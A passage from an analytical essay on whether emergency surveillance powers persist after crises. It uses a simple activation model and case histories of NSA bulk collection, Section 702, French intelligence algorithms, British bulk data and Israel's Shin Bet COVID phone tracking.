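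Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that supporters of the ratchet have not identified a mechanism that would let powers rise during a crisis and then keep them from falling. They think long-term technological and demographic change more plausibly explains the growth of executive power. They add that individual rights may have grown too, which a ratchet would not lead one to expect. They also ask why rational people would consent to emergency powers that never ended, rather than insist on an end date. Legislatures often do set end dates, though Gross replies that they then tend to extend them.

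Some historical evidence supports the critics. President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention, during the American Civil War, but only until the perceived threat had passed, according to a Christianity Today review of Posner and Vermeule's book *Terror in the Balance*. Lincoln thought it absurd that Americans would permanently lose their liberties because of wartime arrests. He compared the idea to a sick man growing so fond of emetics that he keeps taking them once he is well, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*. The Christianity Today review also notes that courts began to strike down the government's detention practices within five years of the 2001 attacks.

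The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) argues that measures have become milder from one crisis to the next. In the Second World War the US government held Japanese Americans behind barbed wire for more than two years. After 2001, by the magazine's count, it rounded up fewer than five thousand people, all foreigners. The comparison is evidence against Gross's argument about growing doses, but only for detention, which is expensive and hard to hide. Surveillance is cheaper and less visible, so a government could detain fewer people in each crisis while watching more.

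The objection about the missing mechanism is also stronger against some ratchets than others. Higgs does name a mechanism for agencies and contracts, the people who profit from them, and a city-wide camera network has such people. A face-search function that a few investigators tried during one riot has almost none, and the gendarmerie unit that the CNIL inspected did remove its software. A post on a Temple University law-journal blog suggests another mechanism, that constitutions are badly designed for the return to normal. A power can last without a lobby if officials need one decision to start using it and nobody has the job of ending it.

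Some economists rejected Higgs's theory because certain crises left no lasting mark on government spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answered that the more important legacies are institutional and ideological. He cited the taste for power that a generation of American officials acquired in wartime departments in the 1940s. He may be right, but a theory that rests on such legacies is hard to refute. It is easier to check whether a crisis brought a single tool into use, because the tool is either on or off.

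Even if a forbidden tool stays in use, the rules have not necessarily failed. Vermeule (2008) concedes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. By that standard, turning the tool on is not a failure if well-informed legislators would have approved it, and keeping it on is a failure only if the threat has passed or the tool does not help against it.

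### Use that needs no crisis

Function creep can happen without an emergency. *The concept of function creep*, a 2021 article by Bert-Jaap Koops, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. He asks why writers call some expansions function creep and others innovation, and answers that the difference depends on how the change happens.

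This definition suggests how a system can reach a use that people would have rejected in an open vote, if no one calls one. People accept a data system for a particular activity, and its operators then extend it in steps that hardly anyone notices. Together the steps change what the system does so much that people would have had good reason to object.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, criticises this view for treating creep as an exception, on the grounds that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and people should expect it. BriefCam fits both descriptions. The update that added its face search was imperceptible in Koops's sense and also ordinary business for a software company. The riots of 2023 were only an occasion to use the face search.

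### The case for having the tool ready

Some people regard a stored capability as a benefit. They argue that crises will come and that some useful tools take longer to build than a crisis allows. Abiri and Guidi, who write about the strain that the pandemic put on constitutions, cite the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm's 2007 warning that another pandemic was certain. Israel could trace coronavirus contacts by phone in March 2020 because the Shin Bet already had the data. They conclude that a ban on building such tools can lead to deaths, and that lawmakers should allow people to build them and control how they are used.

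Higgs's history contains a counterexample of sorts. Between the world wars, Congress gave the US armed forces only the bare essentials. After France fell in June 1940, it approved billions, and the country spent more than 300 billion dollars on war goods and services from 1941 to 1945. According to Lanke's extracts, much of the money was wasted, but the effort still succeeded. So a rich country can build very quickly in a crisis that lasts for years, but a city looking for an attacker who is still at large has only hours.

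Readiness can also mean having rules ready. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), points out that manuals for emergency workers require rules drawn up in advance. He was arguing against the Bush administration's supporters, who thought legal rules got in the way of fighting terrorism. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution*, likewise wants new constitutional rules in place, since he expects politicians to answer each attack with more repressive laws. On this view, a state could choose the judge, draft the form and set the end date before deciding whether to buy the software.

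The argument from readiness also depends on the tool working. Live matching cannot find an attacker who is missing from police databases, and the two attackers in Biometric Update's report seem to have been missing from them.

### A simple model

A small model shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let c be the chance that a crisis occurs in a given year. Let a1 be the chance that officials activate the tool in a crisis if they already have it, and a0 the chance if somebody must first build or buy it. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n years is 1 − (1 − c·a)^n, where a is a1 or a0, whichever applies.

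The inputs in this example are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. Suppose a crisis occurs every ten years on average (c = 0.1), and the chance that it leads to activation is a1 = 0.5 for a stored tool and a0 = 0.1 for one that does not exist yet. A stored tool then has a yearly chance of activation of 0.05, and the chance of at least one activation in 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. For a tool that does not exist yet, the yearly chance is 0.01 and the 20-year chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

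The gap depends on how long it takes to get the tool. Suppose that political pressure to activate it fades at a constant rate and lasts m days on average. The chance that the pressure outlasts a delay of d days is then e^(−d/m), which gives a0 = a1·e^(−d/m). With m = 60 days and the other inputs unchanged:

| Extra delay to get the tool | Chance of activation per crisis | Chance of at least one activation in 20 years |
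|---|---|---|
| None (stored) | 0.50 | 64% |
| 7 days | 0.44 | 60% |
| 30 days | 0.30 | 46% |
| 97 days | 0.10 | 18% |
| 365 days | 0.001 | 0.2% |

If a supplier can deliver within a week, a ban on owning the tool lowers the chance of its use by only four percentage points. Long crises also narrow the gap. If the pressure lasts 600 days on average, as it might in a pandemic, even a delay of 97 days leaves a 58 per cent chance of use.

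A ban on possession matters only for the delay it adds beyond the time needed to lift a ban on use. Italy took 99 days to get from a draft decree in parliament to live facial recognition. A supplier who needs a month could have installed the system in that time, so a country with equally slow lawmaking would gain nothing from banning possession, unless the ban also stopped the police from ordering the system until the law had passed. If an emergency decree takes one day, almost all of the delivery time is extra delay. The choice between banning use and banning possession therefore matters most where the government can lift the ban on use quickly.

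Function creep adds a yearly chance f that someone uses the tool for a forbidden purpose without any crisis. The chance of at least one activation over n years becomes 1 − ((1 − c·a)(1 − f))^n. With f = 0.05, the stored tool's chance rises from 64 to 87 per cent. Function creep requires an existing tool, so the chance for an unbuilt tool stays at 18 per cent until somebody builds it. If function creep is common, the case against storing tools is stronger than it is under the crisis theories.

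The formula treats one month of use like twenty years of it, so it needs a term for persistence. Let r be the chance that a tool in use one year stays in use the next year without a new crisis, and let x = c·a. If u is the chance that the tool is in use in a given year, next year's value is x + r(1 − x)u. Starting from zero and adding up 20 years, with f set back to zero, gives the expected number of years in use:

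| Chance of staying on each year (r) | Stored tool | Tool that must first be built |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off within the year) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (never switched off) | 7.8 | 2.0 |

With these inputs, a stored tool that officials reliably switch off is in use for one year out of 20, while a tool that they must first build but never switch off is in use for two. So a sunset clause that works can limit use more than a ban on building does. But if Gross is right that renewals are routine, r is close to 1 whatever the statute's terms.

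The argument for keeping a tool ready also depends on how long its use persists. Let B be the good that one use does in a crisis, H the harm from each year of use, and r the chance that use continues from one year to the next. Leaving aside later crises, a tool stays in use for 1/(1 − r) years on average, so keeping it ready is worthwhile only if B exceeds H/(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the good must be more than five times the yearly harm. People who disagree about keeping tools ready may therefore agree about B and H and differ only about r.

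The model leaves out three effects. Gross's growing doses would raise a1 after each activation, and a public failure of the tool might lower it. A tool that prevented some crises would lower c and strengthen the argument from readiness.

### What the case histories can test

Each account has consequences that a historian could check for a particular tool.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
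|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Officials activate tools they already wanted; use falls after the crisis but stays above its earlier path, and those who profit defend it | Officials switch the tool off completely and keep no new powers, staff or contracts |
| Emergency becomes normal | Legislatures renew temporary powers, officials apply them to other matters, and the next crisis brings stronger measures | Powers lapse on time, and later crises bring milder measures |
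| Function creep | Use spreads in small steps, often before any crisis | New uses begin only after an open decision |
| Governments give powers back | Use follows the threat and ends with it; courts and legislatures recover their influence | Use continues although the threat has passed and nobody offers a new reason |
| Readiness | Tools that existed beforehand help in time, and late ones do not | Stored tools make no measurable difference, or new ones arrive quickly enough to do as well |

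If police still use a tool years after an attack, more than one account could explain it. Supporters of the ratchet account will point to the people who profit from the tool, and Posner and Vermeule could answer that the threat has lasted too. Higgs expects officials to redefine the threat to keep a programme going, so a change in the stated purpose soon after the original danger has passed is better evidence for a ratchet than continued use alone.

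Dates help distinguish the ratchet from function creep. If officials used the tool for a forbidden purpose before the crisis, as in New Orleans, the crisis did not cause the first use, though it may have made the use more widespread or harder to end. If they had the tool but left it alone until the crisis, the crisis is a more likely cause. If they bought it only after the crisis began, a ban on possession would have delayed its use by at most the delivery time, compared with a ban on use alone.

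## Case histories: counter-terrorism surveillance after 2001

The dates needed to tell a ratchet from function creep are unusually well known for American surveillance after 11 September 2001. The programmes began in secret, but inspectors, an oversight board and a leak have since made most of their history public. The main agency involved is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. France and Britain also expanded their collection of communications data to fight terrorism, but started with different tools and laws.

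### What the NSA could do before the attacks

The NSA already intercepted the communications of terrorist suspects abroad, and the limits on this depended largely on where it intercepted them. Under a presidential order of 1981, it could collect foreign communications, which its rules defined to include calls with only one end abroad. But to take such a call from a cable inside the United States, it generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that Congress had created in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The joint report of the Inspectors General of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) sets out these rules.

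The NSA also had a method it could not fully use. Contact chaining starts from one telephone number, lists every number in contact with it, then repeats this for each number on the list. It needs only metadata, such as who called whom and when, not what they said. In 1999 the NSA planned to chain through American numbers while masking them from its analysts. That December the Justice Department ruled that this would be illegal surveillance under FISA. The NSA revived the plan within days of the 2001 attacks, according to a leaked inspector general's report summarised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

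A collection program called ThinThread went unused for a similar reason. Engineers showed it to the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, in 1999, as The Week's *Deep State excerpt* recounts. It worked well in pilot tests, according to reporting by Jane Mayer that the blog emptywheel quotes, but it kept recording when a trail crossed into the United States. It therefore picked up more Americans' communications than other systems did, and the law forbade monitoring domestic communications without a warrant.

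### The authorisation of October 2001

On 14 September Hayden approved wider contact chaining under the NSA's existing authority, and the agency's lawyers added a handwritten note that analysts could not chain an American number without a court order. Vice President Dick Cheney then asked the CIA's director, George Tenet, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden told Tenet that it could not under its existing authority, so Tenet asked what it could do with additional authority. Hayden asked staff who were already working on gaps in collection, and they looked for powers that would be useful and technically feasible.

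On 4 October 2001, 23 days after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush signed an authorization drafted by David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel. It let the NSA intercept international calls and emails without a court order if the agency had probable cause to believe that a participant was engaged in international terrorism. It also let the NSA collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk. The NSA gave the programme the cover name Stellar Wind.

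Days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment to FISA that would let the president authorize surveillance without a court order. On 20 September the NSA's general counsel asked the White House whether the idea had merit, but the inspectors general found no record of a reply. FISA already allowed 72 hours of emergency surveillance before a court order, but Hayden thought this process was too slow because the attorney general first had to be sure that the case would satisfy the court.

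The first Justice Department opinion to deal explicitly with the programme is dated 2 November 2001, four weeks after the programme began. John Yoo, who drafted it, conceded that the order was "in tension with FISA" but argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security.

### Forty-three signatures

The first order expired after 30 days. Bush signed 43 such orders between October 2001 and December 2006, or one every 45 days on average. If each renewal had carried even a 5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance of all 42 being approved would have been about 12 per cent (0.95^42).

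The renewal procedure made refusal very unlikely. Before each renewal the CIA, and later a counter-terrorism centre, wrote a memorandum on the current threat. The CIA official who coordinated the early memoranda recalled that the White House had supplied a closing paragraph recommending that the president authorise the surveillance. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, sometimes found that a draft did not make a compelling case and asked for more information about threats. No CIA director ever withheld a signature. The memoranda did not routinely assess whether the programme had helped against earlier threats, so renewal depended on whether terrorists were still dangerous, which nobody was likely to deny.

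At least one renewal narrowed the powers. The first order was loosely worded and would have allowed the NSA to intercept calls with both ends in the United States. Hayden said he had not noticed this until Addington raised it, and that the NSA would not collect such calls. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the second order no longer allowed this, and the surveillance clause went through seven versions over the life of the programme.

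Government lawyers brought about the largest cut to the programme. Until May 2003 Yoo was the only person in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, who knew of it. His successors reviewed his work and doubted that they could defend all of it. On 11 March 2004 the White House counsel signed the renewal in place of the attorney general. Within weeks Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata and limited interception to al-Qaeda, its affiliates and other groups that he judged to be at war with the United States. No newspaper had yet reported on the programme, so the correction came entirely from inside the government, and it required more than one lawyer to have read the orders.

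### From presidential orders to court orders

The internet collection stopped for only about four months. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the surveillance court allowed it to resume under a FISA provision for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. She limited collection to channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorist messages, and allowed analysts to search only for accounts that they had specific grounds to suspect.

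The telephone companies had been giving the government records of nearly all their customers' calls, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails. The newspaper had not discovered the handover of call records, but the companies grew nervous about their position, so in 2006 the government sought a court order that would compel them to provide the records.

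The government chose Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act as the legal basis for collecting call records. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government conceded that most call records had nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because chaining works only on a complete collection. On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order, without explaining why the argument was right. The NSA went on receiving the same records without interruption. The court renewed the order about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining it until August 2013.

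Congress renewed Section 215 in March 2006, after months of public debate about its scope. During that debate, the executive's lawyers were working out how to use the section for the telephone programme, but this was not part of the public discussion. Officials had already put the tool into use by secret order, and the new reading of the existing law gave them a legal basis that could last.

The court's rules did constrain the NSA, but some of the agency's software was older than the rules. The agency had built an "alert list" under the presidential orders to check incoming records against numbers of interest to its analysts. From May 2006 the court allowed searches only for numbers with a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. The alert list kept running, and in January 2009 it held nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met that standard. Justice Department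 lawyers learned of this at a briefing and told the court. The NSA tried several times to repair the software, failed, and shut the list down.

### What the telephone records achieved

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents that revealed the telephone programme. By then the NSA was tracing contacts up to three steps from a suspect's number. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach 1,010,100 numbers.

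The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, found that the programme had shown "minimal value" against terrorism. It could not identify a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly the records gave investigators more contacts of people they already knew about, or showed that a foreign plot had no American link. The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, partly because the section allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of its five members dissented.

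Intelligence officials relied on the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. According to their statement in the records of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the FBI passed Zazi's number to the NSA, and the NSA's report gave the FBI its first information about the telephone of an associate, Adis Medunjanin. The programme was meant to provide such information quickly. But the FBI already had Zazi's number, and the statement adds that the contact corroborated other early information about Medunjanin. This fits the board's view that the programme largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

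NWAonline reported in 2015, when the government released more of the inspectors general's report, that secrecy had hampered the wider programme, Stellar Wind, and that intelligence officials had struggled to name attacks it had thwarted.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of telephone records. The USA Freedom Act, passed that June, ended the programme by barring the government from using Section 215 to collect records in bulk, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a later report. Telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to a particular target. The NSA ended this narrower programme in 2019.

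The bulk collection therefore lasted 14 years. To pass the simple model's test, its benefit in the crisis had to be more than 14 times its yearly harm, but the board found almost no benefit.

### The Patriot Act's end dates

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 with a sunset clause, which set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005 unless Congress voted to extend them. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept end dates for Section 215 and for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another, and then postponed those dates several times, once by only three months. Both provisions expired in March 2020, when the House and the Senate failed to agree on another extension. A savings clause still let the government use them in investigations that had begun earlier.

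Fourteen of the 16 temporary powers became permanent in less than five years, and the other two lasted 14 years past their first end date. Congress insisted on end dates in 2001, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, but then extended them, as Gross would expect.

The end dates did have some effect, though. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and that deadline forced the vote that produced the USA Freedom Act. Earlier deadlines had also forced votes, but the public did not yet know about the bulk collection, and Congress let it continue. End dates seem to work best when legislators and voters know what they are renewing.

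### Section 702

The interception of international calls and emails also came under the surveillance court's supervision in January 2007, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 2008. Section 702 of FISA let the government target only foreigners abroad, with the help of American telephone and internet companies. The court approved general procedures once a year instead of issuing an order for each target. The NSA also collects the targets' exchanges with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

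Congress renewed Section 702 three times, most recently in 2024 for two years. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted another 18 months without changes (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*), but members of both parties objected. Congress passed a stopgap to 30 April, then extended it to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, and the section expired the next day for the first time since its passage. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the expiry.

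Surveillance under FISA Section 702 continued after the law ended. The 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they run out, and the court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Collection can go on until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. A government that expects such a law to expire can extend its surveillance by up to a year by renewing the certification shortly beforehand.

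The grace period also removed the pressure on lawmakers to decide. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that they were in no rush. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had asked the administration to prepare, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had authorised surveillance in the same way in October 2001.

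The dispute was still open in late November. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew the programme before the newly elected Congress was seated, Sledge (2026) reported for The Intercept in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches. Supporters hoped to pass the renewal through the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

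The case for Section 702's usefulness is stronger than it was for the telephone records. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official documents by the news site anoni.net. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the collection has prevented. The number of targets reached 349,823 in 2025. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

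### France: an experiment that became permanent

France built its tool after the attacks of January 2015, when gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris, including journalists at the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The government was already preparing an intelligence bill, and parliament passed it that summer. One article let the intelligence services require telecommunications companies to run algorithms on the connection data passing through their networks, to look for patterns that may reveal a terrorist threat. The algorithms do not identify anyone at first. If one finds a pattern, the prime minister may authorise the services to identify the person, after an independent commission has given its opinion.

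Parliament allowed the algorithms only against terrorism, and only as an experiment until the end of 2018. The prime minister did not authorise the first one until October 2017, 27 months after the law. That same month, with hardly any experience to judge the experiment by, parliament extended it to the end of 2020. Parliament later extended it again to cover 2021. In July 2021 it made the power permanent and also let the algorithms process web addresses, which can reveal what a person reads. By then only three algorithms had gone into operation.

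A law of July 2024 extended the algorithms to foreign interference, again as an experiment. The spread to other purposes has met some resistance: in June 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down provisions on the algorithms in a law against drug trafficking. The counter-terrorism algorithms remain part of permanent law in 2026. The extensions fit Gross's account of emergency powers that become normal. They are function creep in the ordinary sense but not in Koops's, because parliament debated them openly.

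### Britain: an old statute with a new use

In Britain, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give telecommunications companies secret directions in the interests of national security. The section did not mention bulk data, but from 2001 GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, used such directions to obtain communications data in bulk, and MI5, the domestic security service, did so from 2005. Parliament never voted on this use, and the public did not know of it.

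The home secretary, Theresa May, disclosed the agencies' bulk collection on 4 November 2015, when she presented the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, ruled that the collection had violated the right to privacy until that disclosure. The new act gave the agencies an explicit power to collect in bulk and required a judge to approve each warrant. The tribunal had objected largely because the public could not have known the rules, so publishing rules met much of the objection, and the collection continued.

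MI5 used its data far more than the NSA used the American telephone records. MI5 made 20,042 applications to search its data in 2015, while the NSA searched its database from about 300 starting telephone numbers in a year. MI5 also had to delete its data after 12 months, while the American limit was five years. MI5's frequent use makes the finding that the American programme had minimal value a poor guide to the British one, though it does not prove that the British programme prevented attacks.

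### What was stored and what was new

| Programme | Before the crisis | Route into use | Has the use ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception of international calls and emails | Equipment and staff worked on foreign targets; taps on US cables needed a court order | Secret presidential order, then court orders, then a statute | No; the statute expired in 2026, but collection continues |
| Bulk US telephone records | Method and database existed; telephone companies held the records | Secret presidential order, then a new reading of Section 215 | Yes, in 2015 |
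| Bulk US internet metadata | Method existed; bulk collection of Americans' data was new | Secret presidential order, then a new reading of FISA | Yes, in 2011 |
| French algorithms | Nothing in operation | New statute | No; permanent since 2021 |
| British bulk communications data | Legal power existed; the collection was new | Secret use of a 1984 statute | No; on a new legal basis since 2016 |

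The interception of calls and emails is the clearest case of an emergency bringing an existing capability into use. The inspectors general wrote that the NSA collected and analysed this content the same way it had under the 1981 order, and that most of the targets were foreign phone numbers and email addresses. A ban on building the equipment could not have prevented this use without also ending the NSA's lawful work abroad.

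The telephone records are a mixed case, because the NSA already had a system for searching them but the supply of American records was new. According to *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces, the NSA stored them in MAINWAY, its main contact-chaining system, which also held metadata from overseas. The NSA had never tried anything like this before, according to The Week's extract. Collecting them still took only weeks to arrange, because the companies already kept the records for billing. A ban on possession would have caused much delay only if it had covered the companies' archives.

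The French case shows a weakness in the simple model. If political pressure lasts 60 days on average, a tool that takes 27 months to arrive has practically no chance of use under the model. Yet the French algorithms came into use, because the pressure had to last only until parliament passed the law. After that, the services could build at their own pace. Further attacks in November 2015 and July 2016 kept attention on the subject, but a statute stays in force without another attack. Requiring a tool to be built before it can be used therefore protects people less if lawmakers can approve the tool in advance. Israel went further with a 2002 law that authorised a database of phone metadata, well before the database was put to another use in the pandemic.

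### Did courts and legislatures correct the excesses?

Defenders of emergency powers can point to many corrections. Government lawyers forced cuts to surveillance in 2004, the surveillance court disciplined the NSA in 2009, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. In Britain a tribunal ruled against the agencies and parliament replaced the 1984 power. FBI searches for Americans' data under Section 702 were 94 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2022, after Congress had written the bureau's approval procedures into law. The American oversight board found no sign of bad faith and described the breaches of the court's rules as mostly unintentional. On this view the system worked as Posner and Vermeule would expect, with the executive acting first and the other institutions recovering their influence as the fear subsided.

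The timing partly supports them. The cuts of 2004 came before any disclosure, and the NSA let the internet metadata collection end in 2011, before Snowden's leak, because an internal review had concluded that the programme was of limited value. The threat memoranda had never supplied that kind of review.

But outsiders could correct only what they knew about. The courts and Congress acted against the telephone programme after Snowden's leak, 12 years after the programme began, although some judges and members of Congress had known of it for much of that time. The oversight board might have acted sooner, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first article about the leak appeared. By contrast, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to mine personal data, in 2003, while it was still in development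 and after the press had described it.

Many of the corrections also changed a programme's legal basis but left the collection running. Three of the five programmes in the table are still in use, each now with a published rule and some outside control. Defenders can fairly call that an improvement over secret orders, but a person who objected to the collection itself would see little difference. In September 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk telephone programme had violated FISA, nearly five years after the NSA stopped it.

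## Case histories: tracking people during the COVID-19 pandemic

When the pandemic arrived, Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, already held the metadata of all the country's phones under the 2002 law, for use against terrorism. The law did not allow it to use the data against disease. On 9 March 2020, 17 days after Israel's first confirmed coronavirus case, it began using the data to trace patients' contacts. Israeli judges, members of parliament and auditors argued about the tracing in public almost from the start, whereas the NSA's programmes after 2001 stayed secret for years.

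Moscow also had its tool, a network of face-matching cameras, before the pandemic. Singapore, China and Germany built theirs in response to it. South Korea already had a tracing law but still needed the software.

### The database before the pandemic

Section 11 of the 2002 law lets the prime minister decide which communications data telephone and internet companies must give the Shin Bet. The rules are secret. The head of the service authorises the use of the data for up to six months at a time, without a judge's approval and with no limit on renewals, as Cahane explains in *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (2021). The section was added to the bill after its first reading and attracted little attention. Avi Dichter, then head of the Shin Bet, later said "we tried to pass it under the radar screen".

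The database, known as "the Tool", holds call records, phone locations and browsing histories, so it covers more than the American telephone records do. Israelis learned of it from a newspaper investigation in late March 2020, after the tracing had begun.

For most of two decades the service kept other agencies from using it. Cahane reports that they asked for access but rarely got it. According to the newspaper, proposals to use it to track illegal immigrants and to look for leaks among senior officials both failed. The state comptroller, who audits the government, complained in 2012 that the service had refused to give his office location data for an inquiry into senior security officials. The newspaper's account comes partly from former employees, who had reason to defend the service, but the comptroller's complaint does not.

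### How the tracing worked

Israel's health ministry sent the Shin Bet the name, identity number and phone number of a person who had tested positive. The service looked up where that phone had been in the 14 days before the diagnosis, then searched for people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes. It returned the patient's route and a list of contacts. The ministry then texted each contact an order to quarantine, according to the Brookings commentary *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*. The ministry never had direct access to the database, and the service did not enforce quarantines or approach citizens.

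According to reports cited in Brookings' *Technosurveillance mission creep in Israel's COVID-19 response*, the data locate a phone only to within dozens or hundreds of metres, so they cannot show that two people stood two metres apart. The service flagged people who lived on different floors of the same building. Some people complained that they had to quarantine after only a phone call with a patient, possibly because the service also used call records.

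### Five legal bases

| Period | Legal basis | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to mid-March 2020 | Approval inside the Shin Bet | The government replaced it |
| Second half of March 2020 | Emergency regulations | A resolution replaced them |
| 31 March to 10 June 2020 | Government resolution, approved by a parliamentary subcommittee | The government let it lapse |
| July 2020 to July 2021 | Statute | The sunset clause took effect |
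| Five days from late November 2021 | Emergency regulations for the Omicron variant | The government did not extend them |

The service's legal adviser approved the first search, and its director approved a second one on 12 March. The comptroller later found that neither search had a legal basis. The 2002 law did not include public health among the service's purposes, but it let the government add purposes if the parliamentary subcommittee on intelligence agreed. On 15 March the government passed a resolution to do so. The subcommittee refused to approve it without debate and was still debating it when a newly elected parliament took office and the subcommittee dissolved. The government then issued emergency regulations overnight.

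Israel had a caretaker government after three elections in a year, and the prime minister's supporters were blocking the formation of the new oversight committee, according to Brookings. On 19 March the High Court of Justice ordered the tracing to stop unless parliament set up the committee within days, which it did. The court also suspended a separate power that let the police check phone locations to enforce quarantine. The court restored the police power within a week, but the government later abandoned it.

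In *Ben Meir*, its full ruling of 26 April 2020, the court accepted the resolution as a stopgap adopted when nobody knew how dangerous the virus was. It held that continued use required a statute and allowed a few more weeks to prepare one.

The subcommittee's resistance weakened as a coalition formed. At the end of March, its chairman, Gabi Ashkenazi, demanded expert evidence that no alternative existed before he would agree to an extension. A month later, when he was about to become foreign minister, he no longer insisted on it. The late-May proposal to limit tracing to exceptional cases reportedly came from the Shin Bet, not parliament. The powers then expired, reportedly at the request of the Shin Bet's head (Cahane 2020, *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?*).

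Nadav Argaman, the head of the Shin Bet, also pleaded with ministers not to make the service resume the tracing, but it had to when a second wave came. The Shin Bet had reasons not to cling to this new mission, as the tracing disrupted one department's regular work and exposed methods that the service wanted to keep secret. Higgs's theory of the ratchet would lead one to expect the opposite. The pressure to continue came from ministers and the health ministry.

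Parliament passed a three-week law on 1 July 2020 and a longer one on 20 July. The ministry could ask for help only while new cases exceeded 200 a day. Each authorisation lasted at most 21 days, needed the approval of a parliamentary committee and required the government to find that no suitable alternative existed. Israel's privacy authority advised the ministers who reviewed the need for tracing, and it opposed the tracing in all seven opinions it wrote in 2020. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) found that the government still renewed the authorisation almost automatically.

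The court ruled again in March 2021, leaving the law in place but holding that the government had used it unreasonably and disproportionately. From then on the service could trace contacts only if a patient refused to give information, and the government had to set clear criteria. Between September 2020 and April 2021 about 4,500 of 720,000 patients had refused to cooperate with interviewers, so the ruling limited the tracing to well under 1 per cent of cases. The law expired that July.

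### What the phone data found

The State Comptroller of Israel's October 2020 audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, gives the fullest figures. By 3 August 2020, the ministry had sent the service the details of 62,219 patients. The service examined the contacts of 43,250 of them and returned 499,577 names. Of these people, 17,719 (3.5 per cent) later tested positive, compared with about 24 per cent of the contacts whom patients named in interviews. Phone tracking therefore led to about 28 people being quarantined for each infection found, compared with about four for interviews.

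This comparison puts the phone data at an unfair disadvantage, because patients name their families first, and families are the most likely to catch the disease. The service was also meant to find strangers, such as passengers on the same bus, who run a lower risk. After the ministry removed relatives and duplicates, the rate for the service's second period of work was 7.3 per cent. Israel National News reported that in July 2020 alone, phone tracking sent 246,000 people into quarantine and interviews sent 67,000.

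It is harder to say how many of the quarantines were mistakes. The published figures measure different things:

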